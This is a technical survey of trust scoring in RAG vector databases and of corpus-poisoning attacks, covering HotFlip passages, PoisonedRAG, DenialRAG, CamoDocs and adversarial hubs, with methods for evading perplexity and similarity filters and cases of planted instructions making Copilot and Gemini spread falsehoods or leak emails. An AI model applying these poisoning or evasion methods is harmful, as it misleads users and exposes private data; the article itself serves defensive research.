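# Trust scoring of documents in vector databases by their embeddings, and whether it detects adversarial content

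## How vector retrieval works and what a trust score measures

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system keeps a collection of texts, fetches the few that best fit each question, and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. The model can then use information missing from its training data, such as recent events or an organisation's private files. Most RAG systems find the texts by comparing vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. These vectors are stored in a database called a vector store.

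The model generally uses the retrieved texts as evidence, so anyone who can add a document to the store can try to change the answers. A document planted for this purpose is called a poisoned document. To detect poisoned documents, trust scoring gives each stored document a number that should be lower if the document is adversarial. Embedding-level trust scoring computes this number from properties of the document's vector, such as how unusual it is, how many queries retrieve it, and which other vectors lie near it.

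### From text to top-k

A program called a chunker first cuts a text, such as a support article on resetting a router, into passages called chunks, and the system then treats each chunk as a separate document. An encoder turns each chunk into an embedding, which is a vector of fixed length. The encoder is a model trained to place texts on similar subjects close together. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) gives the vector length as 3,072 numbers for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 1,024 for Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. The database saves the vector with the chunk and anything else the operator records, such as source and date.

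The store also adds the vector to an index, which finds near neighbours without comparing the query with every stored vector. In HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a common kind of index, each vector has links to some of its neighbours, and a search follows those links. The results are approximate. The HNSW index tested in *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) returned 93 to 96% of the true ten nearest documents.

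The same encoder, or a second one trained alongside it, also turns the question into a vector. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which the index returns the identifiers of the k nearest vectors and the store then fetches their records. These k documents are called the top-k. The search compares only vectors and does not check that a passage and its vector belong together.

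Nearness usually means cosine similarity. The inner product of two vectors, ⟨a, b⟩, multiplies them position by position and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = ⟨a, b⟩ / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the system scales every vector to length 1, cosine similarity equals the dot product, because dividing by the vectors' lengths changes nothing.

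An example with three-dimensional vectors shows when a new document would be retrieved. Suppose the store holds documents A to D, and X, Y and Z are candidates for admission. There are two queries, Q1 = (0.60, 0.80, 0) and Q2 = (0, 0, 1), and each retrieves the top two documents (k = 2).

| Document | Embedding | Similarity to Q1 | Similarity to Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (stored) | (0.80, 0.60, 0) | 0.96 | 0 |
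| B (stored) | (0.60, 0, 0.80) | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| C (stored) | (0, 0.80, 0.60) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| D (stored) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |
| X (new) | (0.36, 0.48, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Y (new) | (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Z (new) | (0.42, 0.57, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Before any candidate is added, Q1 retrieves A and C. C has the lower similarity, 0.64, so a new document must exceed 0.64 to be retrieved. X does not qualify at 0.60. Y, at 0.80, replaces C and raises the threshold for Q1 to 0.80. An attacker who wants both places needs a second document with a higher similarity than A. For Q2 the threshold is 0.60, which X exceeds and Y only equals. Z lies halfway between the queries and would enter the top 2 for both, although it is the best match for neither.

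*Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) reports a bar of about 0.68 for entering the top 10 in a collection of 100,000 documents. Each query has its own bar, which depends on the documents already stored near that query. The bar can therefore be low for a subject the collection barely covers, however large the collection is.

### Who can write to a store

Many vector databases continuously take in documents from sources that are at least partly open. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma) lists public wikis and forums, crawled web pages, user uploads, customer-support tickets and shared knowledge bases. An AI agent that saves notes on what it reads for later use adds another source, since text from a hostile web page can end up in its notes. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) adds fake news, malicious websites and company insiders, and cites an estimate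 that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The attack in that paper needed far less than this. It used five texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million.

Security firms have shown the same thing on commercial products. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zenity Labs used one crafted document to make Microsoft 365 Copilot repeat chosen falsehoods, and how Noma Security used one shared Google Doc with embedded instructions to make Google's Gemini search leak private emails and documents. A list of approved sources reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who controls an authorised source and can therefore submit malicious documents with valid credentials.

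All of these attackers submit text, which the operator's encoder turns into a vector, so they have to find words whose embedding is where they want it. This makes their placement less precise. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma placed attack vectors directly around a target query, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 to it. When an automatic search had to reach the same spot with a sequence of actual word pieces, the average similarity fell to 0.77, which is still above a threshold of 0.68.

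An attacker who can write vectors directly avoids the constraint. Li and colleagues choose the vector's position first and then attach a text, so the text can be as fluent and plausible as the attacker likes. The attacker doesn't need to break in, because people publish datasets with ready-made embeddings on platforms such as Hugging Face, and users who load them usually assume that the vectors match the texts. Wanger surveyed seven widely used vector stores and libraries and found none that, by default, checks incoming vectors for anomalies or verifies where they came from.

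Wanger's attacker instead smuggles confidential data out inside slightly altered vectors. Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* reports that these vectors still return the right documents in an ordinary search. Wanger proposes a cryptographic signature that ties each embedding to its source text and encoder, so that any later change to the vector breaks the signature. This gives strong protection against someone who rewrites stored vectors, but none against someone who submits a poisoned text, because the encoder processes that text correctly and the signature is valid. A claim that a defence "protects the embeddings" may therefore not cover poisoned texts.

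### What a poisoned document must do

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a poisoned document must meet. Under the retrieval condition, its embedding must be similar enough to the target question's embedding for the document to rank among the top k results. Under the generation condition, the language model must give the attacker's answer when it has the document as context. In their example, the attacker wants the model to answer "Tim Cook" to the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?"

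The conditions can conflict. A document that only repeats the question is almost perfectly similar to it but gives the model nothing to answer with. Earlier attackers had produced strings of random characters that retrievers returned for many different questions, but Zou and colleagues found these ineffective at making a model give a chosen answer. A bare false sentence may mislead the model, but only if its wording is close enough to the question for the store to return it.

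An embedding gives direct information about the first condition, retrieval, but almost none about the second. A good encoder places two sentences that name different people as head of the same company close together, because they are about the same subject. Every useful document also meets the retrieval condition, so closeness to a question can't be the evidence of an attack. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) warns that poisoned documents lie so close to the target query that a classifier using only embeddings may confuse them with relevant clean ones. An embedding-level score has to find some other trace that the attack leaves among the vectors, and whether one exists depends on the attack.

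### The inputs of a trust score

A trust score is a function, and a claim made for one means little until its inputs are on the table. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) has an unusually explicit formula for a retrieved document d:

trust(d) = 0.45 prov(d) + 0.35 c(d) + 0.20 rel(d)

Here prov(d) is a provenance weight from a list of sources (1.0 for a curated source, 0.5 for an unknown one), c(d) measures how far the document's words overlap with those of the other retrieved documents, and rel(d) is the retriever's relevance score. The system drops documents that score below 0.35. A document from an unknown source gets 0.225 for provenance. If an attacker has matched it to the question well enough for a relevance of 0.8, that adds 0.16, and the document passes at 0.385 even if it shares no words with the other retrieved documents. The formula therefore rewards relevance, which is what an attacker works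 to obtain. In the experiments, sources tagged as poisoned received a provenance weight of 0.1, but a deployed system would rarely have that tag.

*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) uses the same word, trust, for a score that also takes in the generated answer and checks whether each document supports it. At the other extreme stands the score in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, which needs embeddings and nothing else. Pathak and Sharma keep a set of M sentinel queries, reference questions that stand in for what users might ask, and record the bar τ for each. The hub rate of a document is the share of sentinels whose top-k it would enter:

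h(d) = (number of sentinels q with ⟨d, q⟩ > τ) / M

If Q1 and Q2 are the only sentinels, X and Y each have a hub rate of 0.5 and Z has a hub rate of 1. A higher hub rate means lower trust.

### When the defender computes it

An admission gate scores a document before any query can retrieve it. The defender then has the text, its embedding, its stated source, the existing collection and the sentinels, but not demand, the record of which real queries retrieve the document. A score based on vectors adds little time to ingestion. Pathak and Sharma measured 29.3 milliseconds for the whole ingestion, of which scoring the document and updating the bars took 0.9. The encoder took most of the total.

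Slower checks on content or source do delay documents. Xu and colleagues distinguish when a document arrives, becomes visible to queries, triggers detection and stops appearing in results. In their tests, checking documents before admitting them delayed clean ones by 6.3 seconds. Provisional admission made clean documents visible within 3 milliseconds but left poisoned ones retrievable while the checks were pending. When the checks fell behind, a deadline that hid every document still unchecked cut the median number of poisoned retrievals from 34 to 7. The deadline doesn't help when a check wrongly approves a poisoned document.

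The defender can also scan the stored collection as a whole. Habler and colleagues built a scanner that samples queries, runs them against the index and counts how often each document is returned. *CleanBase* (2026) links similar documents into a graph and examines them collectively before the system goes into service. A scan can examine together documents that were added months apart, which a gate that checks one document at a time cannot do. The drawback is that a document added just after one scan stays retrievable until the next.

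How well a scan works also depends on the probe queries the defender chooses. Li and colleagues took their queries from the stored documents, and their scan largely failed against vectors an attacker had placed where users' questions tend to lie. Running time was a smaller problem, since the search took seconds with an HNSW index instead of the thousands of seconds needed for exact comparison.

A query-time filter runs after the store returns its top k documents and before the model reads them. It can use the actual question, the retrieved documents, their similarities to one another and, if the system logs its queries, a record of which questions retrieve each document. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma point out that a legitimate batch on a new topic attracts many different questions, whereas documents built around one question attract little besides that question. The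 filter covers only the k retrieved documents, so if most of them are poisoned, removing them leaves the model with little to read. Li and colleagues also note that filtering the documents for one answer leaves the poisoned vectors in the store, where later queries can retrieve them.

### Natural hubs and anisotropy

Some documents, called natural hubs, enter the top-k of many different queries although nobody designed them to. High-dimensional geometry produces them. Li and colleagues explain the mechanism with ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose the embeddings scatter around a centre with total variance V, the sum of the variances of all coordinates. The squared distance from an embedding to the centre averages V, while the squared distance between two embeddings averages 2V, because both of them scatter. In a few dimensions, distances vary so widely that many pairs are close anyway.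 In hundreds of dimensions, nearly every distance stays near its average, so a point at the centre is closer to most embeddings than any other embedding is. In their simulations, the effect was almost absent at 10 dimensions, and at 1,000 its probability could reach 1.

Real collections contain many topics, each with its own centre, and Li and colleagues found almost no ordinary documents near these centres, so an attacker can place a document there. Natural hubs also make detection harder, because a defence can flag these legitimate documents by mistake. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma tested their gate on the 1,000 documents that queries retrieved most often, all of them legitimate, and it flagged 862. It flagged only 16 of 1,500 passages that gave definitions or overviews, so general content doesn't seem to make a document a hub.

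Encoders also differ in how evenly they spread their embeddings. Many crowd them into a narrow cone, a tendency called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts have a fairly high cosine. One measure of anisotropy is the average cosine between pairs of queries, which ranges from 0.061 (MiniLM-L6) to 0.740 (E5-large) across the five encoders in *Coverage Is Not Containment*. A cosine of 0.70 is therefore far above average for MiniLM-L6 but slightly below average for E5-large, and a similarity cut-off tuned on one won't work on the other. Anisotropy figures can likewise be compared only if they use the same measure. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma compare the average direction of each topic's queries with the average of all queries, and get 0.466 and 0.961 for the same two encoders.

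### Measuring the errors

The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate documents that a trust score flags. The miss rate is the share of poisoned documents that it fails to flag. Many papers report recall instead, which is the share of poisoned documents that it does flag. A stricter threshold flags more documents of both kinds, which lowers the miss rate but raises the false-positive rate.

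AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random poisoned document as more suspicious than a random legitimate one, and it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier to tell attack batches from legitimate uploads in the same region of the embedding space. Its AUROC was 0.46, no better than guessing.

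A detector can have a high AUROC and still fail to flag any poisoned documents. Habler and colleagues planted 10 poisoned hubs, each aimed at a particular subject area, in a collection that also contained 15 harmless hubs with broader reach, and allowed a reviewer to inspect only the 10 most suspicious documents. The AUROC was 0.995, but harmless hubs took all 10 places, so the reviewer would have found no poisoned documents. In a collection of 5,000 documents, ranking 15 legitimate ones above every poisoned one lowers the AUROC by only 0.003.

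## How poisoned documents match a query and still read as normal text

Before planting a document, an attacker decides which questions should retrieve it. The target may be one question, such as who runs a particular company, or a whole subject, or nearly everything users ask. The attacker also decides how many documents to plant, and whether they must change the answer or only take up places in the top-k results. These decisions affect how the documents are worded and the pattern their embeddings form in the database, so a trust score that catches one kind of attack can miss another completely.

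### Swapping tokens until the vector fits

HotFlip is a procedure from 2018 for fooling text classifiers by changing a few words. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, adapted it to retrieval. They sorted a set of sample questions into groups of similar ones and generated one passage for each group. The passage a for a group Q should have the highest possible average similarity to the questions in it, where E stands for the encoder:

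maximise (1/|Q|) Σ ⟨E(q), E(a)⟩, summed over the questions q in Q

The search starts from an ordinary passage and changes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Running the encoder on every possible replacement would take far too long, so HotFlip estimates the effect. Inside the encoder, each token has a vector of its own. The gradient g gives the direction in which a small change to that vector would raise the similarity fastest. If the current token has vector e and a candidate has vector e′, the gain from the swap is roughly

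gain ≈ ⟨e′ − e, g⟩

One calculation of g is enough to rank the whole vocabulary. The program then tries the top-ranked candidates on the real encoder, keeps the one that helps most, and moves to another position.

This objective doesn't account for grammar or meaning, so after many swaps the passage is a string of fragments. Zhong and colleagues generated one for basketball questions that contains the words "rookie russell arbitration outrageous bull mega litter bulls elk". Russell and the Bulls are related to basketball, but the other words are there only because they move the embedding.

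The passages worked much better on some encoders than on others. Zhong and colleagues counted a success when at least one planted passage reached the top 20 results for a question they had not used to generate the passages. Against an encoder called Contriever, a single passage succeeded for 84.2% of test questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. Fifty passages generated from Natural Questions succeeded for 94.1% of the questions in a separate financial collection. Encoders trained on labelled pairs of questions and passages were harder to attack. On three of these, one passage succeeded for at most 1% of the Natural Questions test questions, although 500 passages succeeded for at least half.

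Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) largely confirmed these results in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. They also cut the time needed to generate each passage from four hours to 15 minutes by aiming at the average embedding of a group of questions, which the program can calculate in advance. In a further experiment, they used no questions and aimed at the average embedding of stored passages instead. Planted passages amounting to 0.01% of the collection then succeeded against Contriever for more than 80% of questions in two collections. The smaller collection has 8,674 passages, so 0.01% is about one passage.

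These attackers had to know the encoder. Zhong and colleagues found that passages made for one encoder succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a similar one and never on one from a different family. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas also measured transfer rates between encoders, and most were zero. Keeping the encoder secret therefore helps against token swapping, but not against a document that matches the question in plain words, because any good encoder will place the two close together.

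The success rates also measure only retrieval, and they drop when the passage must contain a false claim as well. When Zhong and colleagues fixed a sentence of misinformation at the start of each passage and let the search change only the rest, the success rate of a single passage against Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7%. With ten such passages, the rate was 59.6%.

### Why a perplexity filter caught them

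A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number for a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁))

If every token in a text has a probability of 1 in 40, the perplexity is 40. If one token in five instead has a probability of 1 in a million, the perplexity rises to about 300. A few very improbable tokens are therefore enough to make a text stand out, and in a token-swapped passage almost no token is a likely continuation of the one before it.

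A perplexity filter rejects every text above a threshold. Zhong and colleagues scored Wikipedia passages and ten of their own with GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used the average log probability, which ranks texts in the same order as perplexity, and the two groups separated almost perfectly. Ten passages for a single encoder make a small test, but the gap was wide and has an obvious cause. (The swapped passages also had unusually long vectors, which a defence based on vector length can use.)

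The filter measures the perplexity of the text, so an embedding-level score would need perplexity as an additional input. The filter also relies on a weakness of this particular search, which does not favor readable text. Zhong and colleagues expected later attackers to use searches that do.

### One part for retrieval, one for the false claim

In PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues built each document without a search, from one part that secures retrieval and another that carries the false claim. An attacker who doesn't know the encoder can use the question as the first part. The second part is a short passage that supports the attacker's answer. In the example of OpenAI's chief executive, the document would open with the question and continue with a few sentences about Tim Cook running OpenAI.

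The poisoned documents consist of ordinary sentences, and creating them requires no access to the encoder. There are five documents per question, and the false passage is worded differently in each, which raises the chance that at least one enters the top-k. If k is five, they can also take every place, leaving the model without a correct document to compare them with.

The method produces documents that contain the question almost word for word and whose embeddings cluster around it. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that scans each retrieved document and drops it if any passage closely matches the user's question. With this filter, PoisonedRAG and two other attacks that copy the question changed fewer than 12% of answers across three collections and three language models. When the attacks paraphrased the question instead, a detector based on a language model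 recognised the paraphrases and limited the same three attacks to changing between 6.3 and 8.2% of answers on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each require facts from more than one document.

Both detectors need the user's question, so they can't run at an admission gate. A gate could look for documents that open with a question, but legitimate FAQ pages do that too.

### Single documents that explain the right answer away

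Some attackers can edit only one paragraph of a wiki or get only one web page into the index. Their document will usually reach the model together with several legitimate ones, and the model may have learned the correct answer in training. The attack then succeeds only if the model repeats the false claim despite both.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compares five attacks under this restriction. Four of these differ in how they present the false answer. PoisonedRAG, limited to a single document, just asserts it. Direct injection is blunter and words it like an instruction to the model. AuthChain supports it with invented experts or institutions. CorruptRAG presents it as an update, claiming that newer records have replaced the correct answer given in older sources.

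The DenialRAG attack uses a document that names the correct answer, gives a reason for rejecting it, and presents a false answer as the correction. For example, the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes. The planted passage gives the number as 24 and explains the figure of 23 as an error in summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode. The attacker writes the passage in the style of an encyclopedia, in at most 100 words, and puts the question in front of it so that it will be retrieved.

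On Natural Questions, removing the denial from the full passage lowered the average success rate over four models from 79.0% to 58.5%. A passage that corrected an earlier figure without naming it reached 70.8%. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that naming the correct answer ties the rejection to the answer the model would otherwise give.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded on Natural Questions with five of the eight models tested. Each figure is the percentage of 100 questions for which the model's reply contained the attacker's answer. The system had answered all 100 correctly before the attack.

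| Model | PoisonedRAG (one document) | Direct injection | AuthChain | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68 | 50 | 87 | 77 | 89 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 41 | 51 | 44 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 92 | 60 | 82 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 54 | 38 | 76 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 | 34 | 48 | 60 | 60 |

The figures may be somewhat high, because a reply that mentions the false answer only to reject it also counts as a success. Even so, the attacks rank differently on different models. DenialRAG leads on Mistral-7B but is far behind CorruptRAG on GPT-5.5. Zhurekbay and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a model with good knowledge of its own can check a flat contradiction but not a claim that something changed after its training. A defence that compares documents with what the model already knows won't be able to check such claims either.

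Adding clean passages barely reduced DenialRAG's success rate. With 19 of them alongside the poisoned passage, the attack still succeeded for 93% of questions on Mistral-7B and 83% on Llama-3.1-8B.

An embedding-level score has little evidence to use in this case. A document's vector should hardly reflect whether the document asserts, updates or corrects a claim, and with only one poisoned document, the defender has no group of similar documents to look for.

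### Three ways to keep the text natural

The simplest way is to write ordinary prose that restates the question. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma wrote documents that consist of the query's own terms followed by a claim, and planted ten for each target query. All ten passed an admission gate based on hub rate, because each is relevant to one query and not to many. They took all ten places in the top 10, and the language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targets. Without the planted documents it never did. (The ten documents work together, which makes this a coordinated attack.)

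Pathak and Sharma describe the perplexity of these documents as benign-level and report that a perplexity filter doesn't stop them. For comparison, they also produced documents with HotFlip. Planted one at a time, the HotFlip documents passed the similarity threshold for 92% of targets, but their text was not fluent. The plain-prose documents therefore did at least as well at retrieval while remaining fluent.

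The 88% calls for some caution because the planted claim was an arbitrary code, offered as the correct answer. No honest document could contradict it, since the attacker's documents filled the entire top 10. A false date or name in a well-covered subject would be harder to pass off as correct if even a few honest documents remained in the results.

Adversarial decoding is the second way, and it builds fluency into the search. A language model writes the document from left to right. At each step it proposes probable next tokens, and the attacker's program keeps the ones that also bring the embedding closer to the target query q. In its simplest form, the search looks for a text x with a high value of

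log p(x) + λ cos(E(x), E(q))

Here p(x) is the probability the language model gives to the text, and λ sets the balance between fluency and similarity. A small λ produces fluent text that may not be similar enough, while a large λ brings back the fragments that HotFlip produces. At intermediate values, every token comes from a list of tokens to which a language model assigns high probability, so a perplexity filter has little to detect. The extra effort is most useful when restating the question isn't enough, for instance because one document has to match a group of different questions.

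The third way is to take a real passage and change one fact. In a correct article on the fourth season of *Chicago Fire*, an attacker would only need to change the episode count from 23 to 24. The rest of the text keeps its original grammar and style, so the perplexity and embedding should barely change. The altered copy will therefore match mostly the same queries as the original.

In exchange, the attacker gives up control over the ranking, because the copy ranks only as high as the passage it came from. If the original is in the store, both are likely to appear in the same results with different figures. A check for near-identical documents would also find the pair. An attacker who edits the original in place, as anyone can on an open wiki, leaves no second version in the store.

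### Leaving the question out and spreading the documents

CamoDocs avoids both traces of PoisonedRAG, because its documents don't contain the question and their embeddings lie further apart. For each target question, Jung and colleagues have a language model write one set of short, harmless drafts on the subject and another set that supports the false answer. A program cuts the drafts into pieces and pairs each harmless piece with a false one. It then swaps some tokens in the harmless piece, using the same gradient estimate as HotFlip, but to increase the average distance of the harmless pieces from their common centre. A second language model removes the candidate swaps that would raise the perplexity most. The program leaves the false piece unchanged, so the claim remains clear, and joins the two pieces into one document.

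The documents can't spread without limit, because they all have to stay close enough to the question for retrieval. Let c be the centre of the documents' embeddings and q the embedding of the question. Jung and colleagues prove that

average squared distance to q = average squared distance to c + |c − q|²

The last term can't be negative, so the documents are never more spread out around their own centre than around the question. For vectors of length 1, similar algebra shows that if m documents each have cosine s with the question, the average cosine between two of them is at least (m s² − 1)/(m − 1). Ten documents very close to the question, at s = 0.98, must have an average cosine of at least 0.96 with each other. At s = 0.68, roughly the threshold Pathak and Sharma reported for entering the top 10, the minimum is only 0.40. An attacker who aims to pass that threshold only narrowly can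 therefore spread the documents out a lot.

CamoDocs spreads its documents' embeddings less than it could. The average cosine between its documents was about 0.84, compared with 0.90 when the same number of tokens were swapped at random, in the encoder that the TrustRAG defence uses to cluster retrieved documents. Even this modest difference helped the attack, which succeeded against TrustRAG for 29.1% of HotpotQA questions with the chosen tokens and 16.3% with random ones. The success rate fell to 19.0% when the attacker planted 25 documents per question instead of ten, which Jung and colleagues attribute to a denser cluster.

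Poisoned documents are retrieved less often when they leave out the question, and the size of the drop depends on the collection. The next table gives success rates averaged over seven defences, with the range across three language models.

| Collection | PoisonedRAG | CamoDocs | CamoDocs with the question added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 44–46% | 61–63% | 51–54% |
| Natural Questions | 42–46% | 32–35% | 43–49% |
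| MS MARCO | 43–45% | 25–26% | 47–50% |

CamoDocs is clearly ahead only on HotpotQA. PoisonedRAG has the higher average on Natural Questions and on MS MARCO, a collection of Bing queries, but its results are very uneven because the filter that checks for the question stops it almost completely. An attacker who doesn't know the defence may prefer CamoDocs, because its worst result is better than PoisonedRAG's in all three collections.

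Unlike HotFlip passages, CamoDocs documents also work on encoders the attacker has never used. Jung and colleagues chose the tokens with one encoder and tested the documents on three others, with average success rates of 61, 51 and 41% on HotpotQA. The documents are retrieved because of their subject, which every good encoder captures, and only the spreading depends on the encoder used to choose the tokens.

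### Hubs built for thousands of queries

Each of the fluent documents above targets a single question, whereas an adversarial hub is meant to appear for as many queries as possible, on any topic. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) built such hubs from images and sound recordings. The systems they targeted use encoders that place images, sounds and text in one embedding space, so a written query can retrieve a photograph.

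The construction needs a sample of queries Q and one average:

c = (1/|Q|) Σ E(q)/|E(q)|

The point c is the centre of the sampled queries' embeddings, each scaled to length 1. The attacker takes any image, such as an advertisement, and adjusts its pixels to raise the cosine similarity between its embedding and c. A limit on the change to each pixel keeps the image recognisable. Document Z in the earlier example, halfway between Q1 and Q2, is the same construction with only two queries.

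Zhang and colleagues used 100 sample queries to create an adversarial hub that ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions in a gallery of 5,000 images. The most frequent natural hub ranked first for 102. In another of their examples, a slightly altered recording of a barking dog comes up for "A classical concert" and "Soothing jazz tunes". An attacker can also sample queries about one subject, such as cars, so that the hub appears mainly for queries about it.

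Images suit this attack because a program can change thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts while the picture looks the same. Text can't be changed this subtly, because the smallest possible change is a different token. The passages that Zhong and colleagues generated acted as hubs that matched many queries, but achieving this made their wording unreadable. Token swapping depends on gibberish, as Zhang and colleagues say of text attacks on RAG in general, but PoisonedRAG and DenialRAG show that a document aimed at one question doesn't need it.

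An adversarial hub has to appear for an abnormal number of queries to serve its purpose. But a poisoned document written for one question appears for that question and a few close variants, just as an ordinary article on a narrow subject does.

### What a filter missed and what people were asked

The outcome of a perplexity test depends heavily on its threshold. Jung and colleagues set theirs at the highest perplexity of any benign document retrieved for the HotpotQA questions, so that the filter would not remove legitimate text. With this filter in place, the CamoDocs attack still succeeded on 75.9% of questions, PoisonedRAG on 65.1% and CorruptRAG on 85.5%.

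The filter's threshold was a log-perplexity of 9.93. With natural logarithms, as in the formula above, this is a perplexity of about 20,500. CamoDocs documents averaged 401 on GPT-2, and 739 when the program skipped the fluency step. If the filter's scale is comparable, typical documents of either kind would have passed easily. The experiment therefore shows that a threshold set by the legitimate document with the highest perplexity gives almost no protection, but it can't show that CamoDocs documents read normally or that a stricter filter would miss them. A stricter filter would have to be judged by how many legitimate documents it flags, since tables and lists of names can also have high perplexity.

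The examples Jung and colleagues print are odd. One introduces "a well-affected musician" with a role in the "Snapchat County scene" before it turns to the fluent half with the false claim. An attentive editor would probably notice the strange wording in the first sentence. Random swaps spread the embeddings less but had a lower average perplexity of 309, so by this measure the attack gives up some readability to gain distance between its documents.

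Pathak and Sharma's poisoned documents are harder to filter because they are written in plain prose. Their perplexity resembles that of benign text, so no threshold can separate the two. A person might well still be suspicious of a document that gives an arbitrary code as the correct answer, because readers notice whether the content makes sense, while perplexity measures only how predictable the wording is.

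In one of these studies, Jung and colleagues recruited three people to judge each response to 100 HotpotQA questions. The judges saw the question, the correct answer, the attacker's answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the attack had worked. Their majority verdict matched an automatic judge's in 93% of cases, which supports the reported success rates. This is not evidence that people overlook poisoned documents, because the judges were not asked to assess any.

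Zhurekbay and colleagues likewise measured the models' answers but not how the passages appeared to readers. Zhong and colleagues assumed that spam filters and moderators would provide further protection against token-swapped text, but did not test this. The limit that Zhang and colleagues place on the size of pixel changes is meant to make a hub hard to spot by eye, but it does not measure what viewers notice.

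These experiments show that perplexity filters let fluent poisoned documents through, but they don't measure how often a human editor would do the same. Researchers would have to give readers a mix of poisoned and ordinary documents, withhold the correct answers, and count the poisoned documents they accept and the ordinary ones they reject. The *Chicago Fire* passage would be hard to catch in such a test, since a reader who doesn't know the number of episodes will find nothing wrong with the sentence that gives it.

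## Scoring one vector against the rest of the collection

The simplest trust scores compare a new document's vector with a sample of vectors from documents the defender already trusts. They don't use queries or text, so an admission gate can compute them as soon as the encoder has finished. All of them assign low trust to unusual vectors, but they differ in how "unusual" is defined. Such a score can detect an attack only if the attack's vector lies where legitimate documents rarely are.

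### Vector length and norm clipping

The length of a vector, also called its norm, affects retrieval when a store ranks documents by inner product instead of cosine similarity. For a question q and a passage a, with an angle θ between their vectors,

⟨E(q), E(a)⟩ = |E(q)| |E(a)| cos θ

A passage meant for thousands of different questions can't be at a small angle to all of them. Zhong and colleagues reasoned that an attacker would make the passage's vector long instead, which fits the long vectors of their token-swapped passages. Their defence, norm clipping, shortens every passage vector v that exceeds a limit α and keeps its direction:

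clip(v) = v × min(|v|, α) / |v|

They tested clipping on Natural Questions with 50 planted passages. Without clipping, the attack succeeded for 99.4% of questions. With α = 1.75, it succeeded for 0.6%, while ordinary retrieval accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. As α approaches zero, all vectors become equally long and the store in effect ranks by cosine similarity. In that limit, the attack never succeeded and accuracy was 49.8%.

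Norm clipping cannot change the ranking in the many current systems that scale every vector to length 1. A limit of 1 or more leaves the vectors unchanged, and a lower limit shortens them all equally. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) compared ten defences on such vectors, and the norm test in one of them had no effect because every vector had the same length. A defender could still record the length before scaling, but an attacker who knows that the store uses cosine similarity gains nothing from a long vector and can optimise the angle directly.

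Even on unscaled vectors, the test may partly measure word count, which is harmless in itself. Xian, Zhang and colleagues found that vector length exposed poisoned documents when the encoder was Contriever (*On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, 2024). They suspect this happens because Contriever gives longer texts longer vectors.

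### Distance from the centre and from neighbours

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) includes a score based on the average m of all the document vectors in the collection:

d(x) = 1 − cos(x, m)

The score is meant to catch documents optimised for one question, which may drift away from the collection's overall subject matter. The paper describes its detection results as exploratory. The score also has a weakness in mixed collections. If a store holds articles on tax and on cooking, the average embedding lies between the two subjects, where there may be no real articles. An adversarial hub placed there would get the best possible score.

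A nearest-neighbour score avoids the problem by using only the trusted vectors closest to the new one. It is the distance from x to its k-th nearest trusted vector. For vectors of length 1, distance and cosine similarity are related by

|a − b|² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

so a cosine similarity of 0.68 corresponds to a distance of 0.80. Choosing k greater than 1 prevents a single planted neighbour from making a document look normal. This score suits attacks that leave a document isolated, such as a garbled passage or a text on a subject foreign to the collection.

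However, one cut-off won't fit every subject. Support articles about billing may be 0.2 apart, and articles about a rarely discussed product 0.6 apart. Local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density around a document with the density around its neighbours. Let Dₖ(o) be the distance from a trusted vector o to its own k-th nearest neighbour. Then

reach(x, o) = max(Dₖ(o), |x − o|)

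density(x) = 1 / (average of reach(x, o) over the k nearest neighbours o of x)

LOF(x) = (average density of those neighbours) / density(x)

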